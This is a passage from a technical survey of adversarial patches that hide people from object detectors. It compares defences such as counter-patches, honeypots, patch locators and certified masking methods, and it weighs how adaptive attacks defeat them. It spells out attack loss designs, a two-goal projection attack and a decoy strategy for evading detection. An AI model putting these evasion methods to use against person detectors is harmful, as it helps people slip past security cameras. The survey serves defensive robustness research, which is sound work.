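
Judging by the hours they took, the attacks on random deployments may also have run for fewer steps. Each step of the woodpecker attack needs one detector run for a fixed woodpecker and two for a random one, but the attack on the random version took only 1.3 times as long. For the canary, the runs per step rise from two to seven, including one without a canary, and the attack took 2.4 times as long. If every run took equally long, the attacks on the random versions had about two thirds as many steps as those on the fixed ones,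 for a harder problem. This is a rough estimate, because a graphics card can process several pictures in parallel, which would reduce the time added by the extra runs.

An earlier experiment shows how much the results can vary. In the 2023 preprint, Feng and colleagues tested the same four kinds of deployment on 40 images, using a detector older than YOLOv8 and a boat as the fixed canary. They ran the optimiser until it converged, meaning that it had stopped improving, although a better patch may still have existed. The attack evaded the fixed canary on 23 images, the fixed woodpecker on 8 and the random versions on none.

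The evasion rate against the fixed woodpecker rose from 20% in the preprint to 47% in the published paper, while the time per image rose from 9 to 41 minutes. The detector and the attack also changed, so the extra time may not be the cause. Still, the 20% figure was too optimistic as a measure of the woodpecker's strength. The evasion rates against the random versions stayed at zero, which is a point in their favour.

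### A sum is the wrong target for beating every pattern

The form of the loss may also have held the attack back. Both losses add up the results over all patterns, and a patch with the lowest sum isn't always the one that beats the most patterns. Take two invented patches and the YOLOv8 threshold of 0.25:

| Patch | Person's score, left woodpecker | Person's score, right woodpecker | Sum | Outcome |
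|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 | beats one |
| B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | beats both |

Minimising the sum of the scores selects patch A, although only patch B evades the defence completely. A better loss would count only the amount by which each score exceeds the threshold, giving patch A a loss of 0.15 and patch B a loss of zero. Minimising the highest score would also select patch B.

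The canary attack has a similar problem. Its loss keeps rewarding a lower score for the person after the person has disappeared from the output. Lowering the score further doesn't help the attacker and may disturb the canaries, which the patch is supposed to spare. An attacker could instead aim for a person score just below 0.25 and otherwise optimise the patch to keep the giraffe, elephant and zebra visible.

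Nobody seems to have tried either change on these counter-patches, so it is an open question whether they would change the zeros. Both are minor changes to existing code, and a test that omits them can't settle what an attacker with full knowledge could do.

### Removing the candidate boxes

An attacker can avoid the random pick by pushing the score of every box on the person below 0.05, so that the software finds no candidate box and inserts nothing. A patch that achieves this beats every canary and woodpecker, and the attacker doesn't need to know what they look like.

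Feng and colleagues tried this on 40 images with YOLOv8, using the loss

L = α·L_nps + β·L_tv + λ·(highest class score − 0.05)

Subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradient, so this is the ordinary hiding attack with a different weight and a stricter goal. The attack started with a patch of the usual size and stopped after 10,000 steps, or earlier if the optimiser's step size had become negligible. If the score was still too high, the patch was enlarged by 10% and the attack started again.

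The patch's average area rose from 0.218 to 1.050 times the object's area. In one example, where a child covered 33,617 pixels, the candidate box disappeared once the patch reached 27,198 pixels, or 81% of the child's area. Feng and colleagues conclude that such patches are too conspicuous to use.

This is better evidence than the zeros because the number of steps is stated and the patch was allowed to grow until the attack succeeded. The result therefore shows how large a patch the attacker needs, instead of only that an attack failed. A person carrying a board as big as themselves could hide behind a blank one, so an optimised pattern offers little advantage at that size.

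A smaller patch might still work. The paper gives only an average, so some images may have needed a much smaller patch, and an attacker can choose a favourable place and pose. Each size also seems to have been tried only once, so an unlucky start would have led to a larger patch than necessary. An attacker could also wear adversarial clothes instead of carrying a square board, though nobody has reported whether the ones Zhang and colleagues made leave candidate boxes on YOLOv8.

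The defender can respond by lowering the limit for candidate boxes. On the points system that Feng and colleagues used to choose the limit, 0.025 scored 262 out of 300 for YOLOv8, slightly less than the 274 for 0.05. However, a lower limit would produce candidate boxes in more clean pictures, and the software would have to check them.

### Attacks by outsiders

No outside group appears to have published an attack on the woodpecker or the canary, although one could easily have escaped notice. The closest evidence is about other defences.

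In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, adaptive attacks easily got past SAC, the network trained to find and mask patches. They also got past local gradient smoothing, because the attacker could add a smoothness term to the loss and so avoid the sharp differences this defence looks for. PAD, another method that locates patches, was largely unaffected. Zheng and colleagues explain that some defences rely on properties a patch needs to work, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the attack.

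The attack on the fixed canary produced a patch that hid the person without disturbing the nearby giraffe on 69% of the images, so an attacker can usually do both against a single canary. If hiding the person inevitably disturbed the giraffe, no amount of optimisation would help. Whether the two goals conflict when there are six canaries depends on how far the zero results can be trusted.

*SpaNN* (2025) presents a different method for detecting adversarial patches, together with an adaptive attack based on the one by Thys and colleagues. On INRIA, patches optimised to evade *SpaNN* also got past other defences. Jedi and Themis did much worse against them than their designers had reported for attackers who knew about the defence. The patches also reduced the detection rate of a version of ObjectSeeker, even though its masks don't depend on what a patch looks like. According to *SpaNN*, this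 happened because ObjectSeeker's detection rate depends on how effective the attack is.

A canary could have the same weakness, since it tends to miss patches that are strong enough to hide a person but too weak to disturb anything else. An attacker might evade it by making a patch this weak, even without knowing which canaries the defender has or where the software will put them.

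## Earlier defences of the same kind and how outsiders tested them

Independent researchers have attacked two older kinds of defence that resemble counter-patches. In one, software computes a faint pattern for each image and adds it to the whole image to push the network back towards the right answer. In the other, the defender trains a deliberate weakness, called a honeypot, into the network so that attacks exploit it and become easy to recognise. Both protect classifiers against an attacker who may change every pixel, but usually by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under such an attack.

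### Counter-perturbations

An attack usually lowers the network's confidence in the correct label. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed raising it again just before classification. Their "anti-adversary layer" runs the network on image x, takes the predicted label ŷ, and looks for the change γ that minimises

L(x + γ, ŷ)

where L is the network's loss for that label. The layer takes two steps, each moving every pixel value by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network then classifies x + γ. This requires no retraining and has almost no effect on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the layer raised the robust accuracy of one well-defended classifier from 60.53% to 79.21% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

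However, ŷ is the network's own prediction. Suppose a network has to choose between cat and dog, and an attacker lowers its confidence in "cat" from 0.60 to 0.55 and then to 0.49. The layer might turn these values into 0.999, 0.999 and 0.001. The label flips at the same point as before, so the network is no harder to fool. But the layer hides the gradient, so an attacker who looks only at the defended output sees no progress until the label flips.

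Alfarra and colleagues concede that any image that fools the original network also fools the defended one. By that reasoning, the defended network's true robust accuracy is at most about 60.53%, the figure for the original network. They consider an attacker with full knowledge the least realistic kind, and stress the layer's value against attackers who can only submit images and read the network's output scores. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that one attack of this kind needs more queries when the layer is present, though the images that fool the network still exist.

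Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, avoided relying on the predicted label. Their Hedge Defense looks for the change δ that maximises

Σ L(x + δ, c), summed over every class c

with no pixel changing by more than 8/255. It starts from random noise and takes 20 steps. Attacking every class, including the correct one, sounds self-defeating. The idea is that training on attacked images makes the network's output for the correct class change slowly as the image changes, while the outputs for wrong classes change quickly. The same push should therefore do more damage to a wrong label.

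They explain this with a one-dimensional example. Suppose points above 0 belong to class +1, but the network has mistakenly put its boundary at 0.5. An attacker moves a point from 1.3 to 0.3, where the network misclassifies it. The wrong class has the steeper slope there, so Hedge Defense moves the point back to 1.3, and the network classifies it correctly.

The example works because the network's slopes still change at 0, the true boundary, and so already indicate the correct class. An attacker who knows this can look for an image where the correct class has the steeper slope. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Hedge Defense makes things worse on such images, but they expected them to be harder to find.

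Wu and colleagues' Hedge Defense raised their best classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%. The gain was smaller, from 66.15% to 68.61%, when they counted an image as correct only if nine attacks all failed. In these static tests, they generated the attacks without the defence, because including it made the attacks much weaker. They say the defence also withstood several attacks designed with it in mind.

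Against one attack that looks for the smallest successful change, random noise alone raised accuracy from 66.70% to 78.82%, and Hedge Defense raised it to 82.28%. Such an attack is easy to undo because it stops just past the decision boundary. Feng and colleagues similarly found single-picture patches easy to catch.

### The 2022 retest of nine defences

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested these two defences and seven others that run an iterative procedure on each input. Their attacker knew everything except the random numbers the defence would draw. They also measured the robust accuracy of each network without its defence, the baseline missing from the YOLOv8 test of the defensive frame.

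Accuracy is in percent, and time is a multiple of what the undefended network needs.

| Defence | How the attack worked | Reported | Retested | Undefended | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | Queries that use only the predicted label | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Hedge Defense | Approximate gradients averaged over random starts, plus attacks copied from the undefended network | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
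| Differential-equation layer | Attacks copied from the undefended network | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Corrections to hidden layers | Approximate gradients | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Cleaning by label consistency | Approximate gradients, averaged over the cleaning steps | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Cleaning by a jointly trained discriminator | Gradients through the full defence, 100 restarts | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
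| Cleaning by an added discriminator | Approximate gradients | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Cleaning by comparing altered copies | Approximate gradients, averaged over random choices | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Cleaning by a generative model | Gradients through the full defence, averaged over 200 noise samples | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

(The hidden-layer defence faced a weaker attacker, limited to 2/255. Its "reported" figure comes from a rerun of its designers' test, for which they had claimed about 50%.)

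Five of the networks were already robust without the added defence, which made none of them more robust and four slightly less so. The other four had almost no robustness of their own, and their defences raised it to between 3.7% and 33.7%. The generative model achieved the largest gain, but Croce and colleagues note that ordinary robust training does considerably better.

The attack on the anti-adversary layer required no knowledge of the defence. It submitted up to 10,000 versions of each image and used only the label, which the layer doesn't change. This also undermines the argument that the layer helps against attackers who can only send queries. A second attack, computed on the undefended network and then applied to the defended one, lowered the accuracy of both to 63.7%.

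Croce and colleagues had to rebuild Hedge Defense from the paper because its designers had published no code. They attacked a shortened version with five steps instead of 20, averaging over four random starts, and then tested the resulting images on the full version. On two other networks, accuracy was 59.2% and 45.2% with Hedge Defense, compared with 59.2% and 45.0% without it.

Croce and colleagues traced part of Hedge Defense's original gain to the attack software, AutoAttack, which returns the unaltered image when it fails to fool a network. Designers who generated attacks on a robust undefended network and then copied them to the defended one were therefore testing mostly clean images. One network with Hedge Defense scored 69.2% with this default, but 65.9% when Croce and colleagues kept the altered images, including those that had failed to fool the undefended network. Anyone who copies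 patches from an undefended detector to one with a counter-patch should likewise include the patches that narrowly failed.

### The honeypot

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), Shan, Wenger and colleagues wanted attackers to find a weakness that the defender had chosen, which they called a trapdoor. To protect one label, they blended a faint 6-by-6-pixel square into some training images and trained the network to give those images that label. To protect every label, they gave each label its own set of five smaller squares.

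An attacker who searches for a small change that produces the protected label should then find something that affects the network as the square does. To recognise this, the defender records the network's average internal activity h on images with the trapdoor, which serves as a signature φ. The detector flags a new image x if

sim(h(x), φ) > τ

where sim is the cosine similarity (1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular) and τ is a threshold. With every label protected, the detector caught at least 94% of static attacks on four datasets while flagging 5% of clean images. Normal accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most.

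Shan and colleagues prove that an image will usually fool the network if it produces internal activity similar to the trapdoor's. They state that they have not proved the converse, that every image that fools the network produces such activity. The defence therefore depends on the attacker not finding images that fool the network without producing it.

### Two goals at once

The designers gave Nicholas Carlini early access to their code, and he broke the basic version in two and a half hours. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, first looked for the change δ that maximises

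L(x + δ, y) − λ · sim(h(x + δ), φ)

where y is the correct label. The first term rewards fooling the network, and the second penalises resembling the trapdoor. This reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46. AUC is the probability that the detector finds a random attacked image more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The designers had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini couldn't explain why it had failed for them. The weight λ mattered a lot, since 5 was too small, 10 was too large and 8 worked.

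His second attack needed no weight. At each step, it tries to fool the network if the label is still right, and to lower the similarity to the trapdoor if the label is already wrong. These goals often conflict, so the attack also removes from each fooling step the part that would affect detection. For example, if the best fooling step is (3, 4) and the detection signal rises in the direction (0, 1), the attack moves by (3, 0). For small steps, this moves the image closer to a wrong label and barely changes the signal. The detector's AUC fell to 0.02, and it caught none of the attacks at a setting that flagged 10% of clean images.

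Keeping the signature secret didn't help. Carlini points out that an attacker can run an ordinary attack on many images and average the network's activity on the altered images. Because the trapdoor attracts ordinary attacks, that average approximates the signature, and the attacker can then avoid it.

The break was partial because the designers changed the defence before publication. The new version compares a random sample of neurons each time and can use several trapdoors per label. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an attacker who knew the signature had succeeded nearly 90% of the time. Sampling 5% of the neurons reduced the success rate to about 40%, a result Shan and colleagues called preliminary.

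Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, developed the two-goal attack further and used it to defeat the honeypot with random neuron sampling. On CIFAR-10, with the detector set to flag 5% of clean images, every attack produced the chosen wrong label without being detected, compared with a 2% success rate in the original evaluation. The honeypot's designers confirmed that the images evaded their detector. The same method raised the success rate against three other detectors from at most 13%, 9% and 3% to 83%, 93% and 99%.

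The random samples may have added little because they were too similar. Shan and colleagues found that almost any moderately large sample of neurons from the later layers gives a usable signature. If the samples were that similar, an image that avoided the full signature would probably avoid most samples too. Random canaries would have the same problem if one adversarial patch could leave most of them undisturbed.

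### How far the comparison with counter-patches holds

An attacker faces much the same problem with a canary as with a honeypot, because the attack has to succeed while the tell-tale signal still looks normal. Feng and colleagues added the two losses, as the honeypot's designers had done in their test. The alternating method, which removes from each step whatever would undo the other goal, can be applied directly to canaries. The honeypot's history is a reason not to trust the zeros for the random canaries until somebody tries that method on them.

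To evade the honeypot, however, an attacker only has to avoid resembling one pattern of activity among a great many possible ones. An attacker who must avoid disturbing six canaries at once may have few options or none. The honeypot is also part of the network's weights, so anyone with a copy of the network can uncover it. A canary exists only in the software around the detector, so the defender can keep it secret and replace it without retraining anything.

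An attacker who knows the correction can include it in the optimisation, whether it is a counter-perturbation or a pre-trained counter-patch, but the counter-patch is easier to include. The anti-adversary layer and Hedge Defense compute a new pattern for every input, so the attacker has to approximate the effect of that computation or find a way around it. A defensive frame is the same for every input, so the attacker doesn't have to do either.

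But a pre-trained pattern can contain information that the network lacks during an attack, whereas the anti-adversary layer can only reinforce the network's current answer. A designer trains a woodpecker on pictures where the hidden people's positions are known, and a sign-maker knows which sign is inside the border. The finding that test-time corrections add nothing to a robust network therefore doesn't necessarily apply to pre-trained patterns. The redesigned signs of Shua, David and Sharif did help against an adaptive attacker, although that method also retrained the network.

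The attackers differ too. In the older tests, they could adjust every pixel of one exact digital image, including the pixels where a defender might put a canary. A patch is confined to one place and has to work when printed, but the attacker still has many possible patches to search. The patches that Feng and colleagues started from in their test on candidate boxes averaged about 11,000 pixels, each with three colour values that can vary widely. A whole CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, and the attacker may change each one only slightly. The near-total success rates against the honeypot therefore can't be used as either an upper or a lower limit on the success rate of a printed patch.

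Croce and colleagues suggest that a slow defence could be worthwhile if it forces even more computation on the attacker. This seems less promising for patches, because an attacker can optimise a patch once, print it and use it for months, while the defender has to run the detector extra times on every frame that needs it.

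## Plain masks laid over the adversarial patch

The simplest second patch is a blank square. If software covers the whole adversarial patch with one, none of the attacker's pixels reach the network. When Feng and colleagues tried blank blocks in place of a woodpecker, the detector still missed the hidden people, but those blocks covered only part of the adversarial patch.

The software has to cover the whole adversarial patch without knowing in advance where it is. Some defences search for the patch and cover what they find. Others cover each possible location in turn and compare the network's outputs.

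### Searching for the patch

Segment and Complete (SAC, 2022) uses a network to label each pixel as patch or not patch, then extends the marked pixels to a full shape and removes that region. PatchZero (2023) also marks individual pixels and repaints them with an average colour.

Zheng and colleagues filled the marked regions with black, grey or reconstructed background. Black worked better than grey and reconstruction gave mixed results, but these differences were small compared with the differences between methods of locating the patch.

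Two recent designs put more work into both steps. *DisPatch* divides a picture into a 32-by-32 checkerboard, and a diffusion model regenerates the white squares using the black ones as context, then the black squares using the white ones. Because the model learned from ordinary photographs, it reproduces ordinary content closely but tends to change an adversarial pattern a lot. The software measures how much each pixel changed, sorts the pixels into a low-change and a high-change group, and replaces only the high-change pixels with their regenerated versions. This takes 0.32 seconds per picture.

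*Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes APEX, which borrows the candidate box from Feng and colleagues. APEX crops every region where the detector scores a person at 0.1 or higher, so that a small patch fills more of the image being searched. In each crop, it looks for abrupt edges and for areas that have little in common with their surroundings even after blurring. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general network for outlining objects, then supplies exact shapes. If more than 70% of a shape lies in the suspicious area, another network paints over the shape.

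The table shows AP for people under static attacks in three sets of tests. PAD is an older locator that also uses SAM.

| Tests | No defence | SAC | PAD | New design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 11 detectors | 30.7 | 60.9 | 76.1 | – |
| DisPatch, 3 detectors | 68.6 | 70.1 | 87.2 | 89.3 |
| APEX, YOLOv3, Adv-Patch only | 38.5 | 76.3 | 88.2 | 90.2 |

SAC restores 38 points in one row and less than two in another, which fits Feng and colleagues' suspicion that it mainly recognises patches it has seen before. Wang, Ni and colleagues filmed printed patches at two distances and tested five detectors. In every case, the attack's success rate with SAC matched the rate with no defence to two decimal places, so the locator apparently found nothing that affected detection.

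An attack's measured success in printed tests also depends heavily on how success is defined. A printed Adv-Patch about 30 cm wide hid its wearer from YOLOv3 in 80% to 100% of frames in the tests of *DisPatch*, but a patch of nearly the same size succeeded in only 23% to 30% of frames in the tests of APEX. *DisPatch* counted a person as hidden unless the detector's score was above 0.9, a far stricter threshold than normal. By that measure, its defense cut the attack's success rate to between 17% and 26%.

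### The locator becomes the target

A locator is one more piece of software that looks at the attacker's pixels. Someone who knows about it can add a term to the loss:

L = L_hide + λ·L_find

L_hide is the usual hiding loss, L_find measures how clearly the locator detects the patch, and λ sets the balance between them. The attacker could also try to misdirect the locator. If it marks a person as a patch, the defence covers the person and hides them from the detector. PAD sometimes makes this mistake without such an attack. Zheng and colleagues found that on real footage it tended to mistake people for patches, and several methods that had done worse than PAD on digital images outperformed it.

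Zheng and colleagues nevertheless found that PAD resisted adaptive attacks in their benchmark, while such attacks easily defeated SAC, although its designers had trained it against patches made to fool it. For defences with a usable gradient, such as the patch detector NAPGuard, they added the defence's output to the attacker's loss. For five others, including SAC, they repeated the adaptive attacks the designers had published. They could not trace a gradient through PAD, so they attacked it indirectly, by making the patch resemble its surroundings in the ways PAD is supposed to check.

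Athalye, Carlini and Wagner would replace the steps that have no gradient with a smooth approximation. SAM is itself a neural network, so the obstacle is probably the hard selections that PAD makes around it. Until someone attacks PAD this way, the benchmark shows only that PAD resists one plausible disguise. PAD is also slow. Zheng and colleagues measured about 30 seconds per picture, and other groups report from four seconds to more than a minute.

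The evidence for APEX has a similar gap. Wang, Ni and colleagues ran three adaptive attacks, aimed at the low-scoring boxes, the blurred comparison and the edge detection, and AP was only slightly lower than under static attacks. They note that the adaptive attacks need more passes through the data to converge than the ordinary attack, yet they gave all four 500 passes. The slowest took 50 seconds per pass, or about seven hours in total, and an attacker who needs only one good pattern could easily train for longer.

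Like the woodpecker, APEX depends on candidate boxes. Feng and colleagues needed a patch about as large as the person to push every score below 0.05. APEX ignores boxes that score below 0.1, so an attacker doesn't have to lower the scores as much. Even with this threshold, YOLOv3 boxed only 81% of the labelled people in COCO, a set of everyday photographs, in the designers' tests during development.

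Both new designs judge pixels against the rest of the picture instead of against a fixed limit. DisPatch always sorts pixels into two groups, even in a clean picture, and APEX always starts with the most suspicious 15% of each cutting. This spares the defender from choosing a threshold, but it might let an attacker use a decoy. Suppose that regeneration changes the background by 0.05, the adversarial patch by 0.25 and a sticker of loud black-and-white noise by 0.85. DisPatch splits the pixels roughly halfway between the two group averages, which here is about 0.45. Only the harmless sticker then falls in the high-change group, so DisPatch repairs it and leaves the adversarial patch in place. These numbers are invented, and a real decoy might not work as well, but none of the adaptive attacks described for either design includes one.

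### Does escaping the locator weaken the patch?

Defenders hope that a patch made to evade their defense will be worse at hiding people, because the features that give a patch away may be the ones it needs to work. *DisPatch* tests this on YOLOv3. The attacker adds a penalty, weighted by α, for how much the patch changes when the diffusion model regenerates it. The table gives AP for people.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
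|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Patch, no defence | 49.8 | 76.1 | 80.2 | 85.7 |
| Adv-Patch, with DisPatch | 90.3 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| Naturalistic, no defence | 70.7 | 76.5 | 80.8 | 82.6 |
| Naturalistic, with DisPatch | 84.0 | 84.5 | 86.4 | 86.8 |

The undefended detector scores 91.0 on clean pictures. An ordinary Adv-Patch lowers that score by 41 points, and one trained with α = 0.5 lowers it by only 15. As α rises, the locator marks less of the patch, but the patch also does less harm to detection. The gradients of the two goals pointed in opposing directions for almost the whole optimisation, so a step towards one usually undid part of the other.

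That is decent evidence of a conflict, but the attack was a weak way to exploit it. The smallest nonzero weight tested had already removed nearly two thirds of the patch's hiding power, and smaller values such as 0.05 might have balanced the two goals better. The two-goal attack on the honeypot handles opposed gradients better than a weighted sum does, so it would also be worth trying here. Most importantly, the penalty pushes the patch to survive regeneration unchanged, when the attacker only needs the person to stay undetected in the repaired picture. An attacker could optimise for that directly, averaging over the diffusion model's random choices with expectation over transformation.

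*SpaNN* reports a similar conflict for a locator that raises an alarm instead of covering anything. The locator adds up the activity in the detector's first layer and marks the most active spots at 20 cut-offs, so the attacker has no single cut-off to stay below. It then uses a small network trained to recognise how the clusters of marked spots change from one cut-off to the next. *SpaNN* trained five adaptive patches for YOLOv2 at each of seven weights. Once the weight was high enough to affect the alarm, the share of pictures successfully attacked fell faster than the share of attacks caught.

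Separate curves for hiding and for alarms don't show how often the attacker wins, because an attack succeeds only if it hides someone and raises no alarm in the same picture. If a patch hides people in 40% of pictures and the alarm fires on 60%, the attacker could win in anywhere from 0% to 40% of them, depending on how often the alarm fires when someone is hidden. The attack is also difficult to optimise. Marking and clustering have no usable gradient, so the attacker has to substitute steps that do, and the attack's success depends on how closely they match the originals.

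Independent results on patches that look like ordinary pictures support the idea of a trade-off. SAC barely detects the dog-like patches in the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, where AP was 73.48 without SAC and 73.47 with it. But these patches do less damage even without SAC. Adv-Patch left AP at 33.89 without SAC and 52.37 with it, so an attacker facing SAC would still have done more damage with Adv-Patch, even though SAC partly detects it.

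The trade-off does not always hold. The clothing attack Adv-Cloak was not tuned against SAC, but it still left AP at 4.17 with SAC running because it was unlike the patches SAC had learned. Zheng and colleagues then retrained SAC on their much larger collection, with Adv-Cloak held out, and AP against Adv-Cloak rose to 71.29. An attacker can still look for patches that the retrained SAC misses.

Against image classifiers, Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, went further and made patches that people can hardly see. Their method looks for a region that matters to the classifier but has enough texture to conceal changes. It starts from the picture's own pixels and penalises changes that a human eye would notice. Each step changes red, green and blue by the same amount to preserve the base colour. When 28 people with a background in machine learning compared attacked and clean pictures, they picked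 out these patches only 4.2% of the time.

The table below shows how often the patches made a ResNet-50 classifier label a picture "toaster". The first row is for the conspicuous printable patches that Brown and colleagues introduced.

| Patch | SAC | Jedi | Jujutsu | DIFFender | DiffPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 2.7% | 46.8% | 0.0% | 35.5% | 33.2% |
| Low-visibility | 100% | 78.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

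Dutta and Zhang made the patches in advance against the undefended classifier, so these attacks are static, and adaptive ones could only do better. Like DisPatch, DIFFender and DiffPAD use diffusion models to regenerate the suspicious region, which doesn't help when the software fails to identify the right region.

However, the attackers made each patch for one exact digital picture, as in the YOLOv8 tests of the frame and the canary. They also chose the best place for the patch and covered 14% of the picture's area. The conflict that *DisPatch* and *SpaNN* report may come as much from needing one patch to work in many pictures as from how detectors work.

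### Covering every position

A defender who can't trust a locator can use *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022), which doesn't need one. It assumes that the picture contains one patch of at most a certain size, and prepares a set of blank masks such that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is. It then runs the classifier on masked copies of the picture in up to two rounds.

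1. Apply each mask alone and classify the result. If every answer is the same, output it and stop.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority. Keep it in place, add every mask in the set in turn, and classify again. If all of these answers match the one that mask gave alone, output that answer.
3. If no mask passes this check, output the majority answer from the first round.

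Suppose the picture shows a dog, four masks (A to D) each cover a quarter of it, and the adversarial patch lies under mask C. The attacker wants the model to answer "cat".

| First mask | Answer alone | With A | With B | With C | With D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | – | – | – | – | majority |
| B | fox | fox | fox | dog | fox | rejected |
| C | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | output "dog" |
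| D | cat | – | – | – | – | majority |

A simple vote would have chosen "cat". The prediction with mask C differs from that, and it passes the second round because mask C keeps the patch covered whichever second mask is added. The prediction with mask B also differs, but it changes when mask C is added and covers the patch, so the software rejects it.

The guarantee requires the classifier to give the right answer under every pair of masks, which the defender can check on a clean picture with a known label. If it does, no patch within the size limit can change the output. Mask C hides the patch, so the answer under it is right, and the first round can't be unanimous for a wrong answer. If the majority answer is wrong, the answer under mask C differs from it and passes the second round. Any other wrong answer fails that round, because its mask is also paired with mask C, and that pair gives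 the right answer. If the majority answer is right, every minority answer is wrong and fails for the same reason, so the majority answer stands.

This argument holds whatever the patch looks like. An adaptive attacker may know the masks, the order of the steps and every weight in the classifier, but can use that knowledge only to choose pixels that mask C removes. Searching for p*, the patch that does the most damage, cannot help the attacker on a certified picture because every permitted patch gives the same output. Certificates therefore give a lower bound on accuracy against the best attack, while a static test gives only an upper bound.

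On ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* reaches 83.9% accuracy on clean pictures and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. This means that for at least 62.1% of the test pictures, no such patch can produce a wrong answer, wherever it is placed. The remaining pictures have no guarantee, though they are not necessarily vulnerable. The software cannot determine whether a new picture belongs to the guaranteed group, because the check requires the clean picture and its label, and the software has neither.

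### What the guarantee costs

The size limit determines how much of the picture the masks hide from the classifier. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a square patch covering 2% of the area is about 32 pixels wide. If the masks have six positions along each side, neighbouring masks start 33 pixels apart, and each must be 64 pixels wide so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. One mask then hides 8% of the picture, and two hide up to 16%. A bigger patch needs bigger masks or more of them, and the classifier has to recognise the object from what is left.

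Six positions along each side make 36 masks, so even a clean picture that gets the same label under every mask needs 36 runs of the classifier. Each mask that produces a different label can add nearly 36 more. To check the guarantee for one picture, the defender has to classify it under 666 pairs of masks, including each mask paired with itself.

The guarantee fails completely if the patch exceeds the size limit, because no single mask then covers the whole patch. Someone close to a camera can exceed a limit of 2%. The 40 cm square patch of Thys and colleagues covers about 5% of a square picture when held by a person 1.75 m tall who fills the picture's height. Two small patches far apart also break the assumption that one mask can cover the attack. *SpaNN* describes ViP, a certified method for vision transformers from 2022, which handles two patches of known size by masking separate regions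 at once.

### Masks for detectors

A detector has to find several objects, so a single vote over the whole picture is not enough. ObjectSeeker (2023) draws 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines across the picture. For each line it blanks out one side and then the other, which gives 120 masked pictures. It runs the detector on all of them, discards boxes that mostly repeat what the detector found in the full picture, groups the rest, and adds one box from each group to the original output.

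Suppose a person 300 pixels tall has an adversarial patch on the chest, from 80 to 160 pixels below the top of the head. One mask blanks out everything below a horizontal line just above the patch, so the head and shoulders stay visible. Another covers everything above a line just below the patch and leaves the legs. If the detector recognises a person in either masked picture, ObjectSeeker reports one, even though the detector misses the person in the full picture.

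The proof is shorter than the one for classifiers because ObjectSeeker adds boxes and doesn't need the masked pictures to agree. It needs only one masked picture in which the patch is gone and the detector still finds the object, since the attacker can't influence the detector's output on that picture. The proof guarantees only that a box overlaps the object. The box may not fit, because the detector may have seen only part of the object, such as the head. The guarantee also doesn't cover patches that create objects which aren't there.

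How well a plain mask restores detection depends on where the patch is. Masking a patch on a wall beside a person leaves the whole person visible, but an attacker would wear the patch across the middle of the body, where masking it leaves the detector only a fragment of the person to recognise.

Three groups have tested ObjectSeeker against static attacks. Their results for Faster R-CNN differ so much that at least one test must be unrepresentative. The table shows average precision (AP).

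| Tests | Attack | No defence | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | T-SEA | 43.67 | 71.45 |
| APEX | Adv-Patch | 43.82 | 66.37 |
| DisPatch | Adv-Patch | 51.0 | 18.4 |

*DisPatch* attributes the last result to pictures with several people, each wearing a patch. A line that removes one person's patch may well leave a neighbour's in view, and then the guarantee no longer applies. This could explain why ObjectSeeker fails to help, but not why it does so much harm. If it keeps every box from the original run, as *SpaNN* describes, it should still find everyone the detector found before. Yet average recall fell from 54.6% to 15.2%, possibly because that test used a stricter score threshold. Zheng and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker's AP barely changed, from 71.45 with one patch to 71.03 with two.

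These AP values show how ObjectSeeker did against particular patches. They aren't certified, and the guaranteed level can only be the same or lower. In the benchmark's test with a single T-SEA patch on Faster R-CNN, PAD reached 84.74 and NutNet, which looks for regions that it can't reconstruct well, reached 86.12. Someone who expects only attackers unaware of the defence would choose one of those over ObjectSeeker. But an attacker who studies PAD or NutNet may find a patch that greatly lowers its AP, whereas ObjectSeeker's guarantee still applies when the attacker knows the defence, as long as its assumptions hold.

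Running time is the other obstacle. Wang, Ni and colleagues measured 1.7 to 4.5 seconds per picture for ObjectSeeker, which is too slow for live video. Allowing for more patches multiplies the combinations of masks, and Zheng and colleagues describe the growth in computation as exponential. At a busy entrance where several people might carry patches, the defender would have to accept either the extra computation or a proof that covers only pictures with a single patch.
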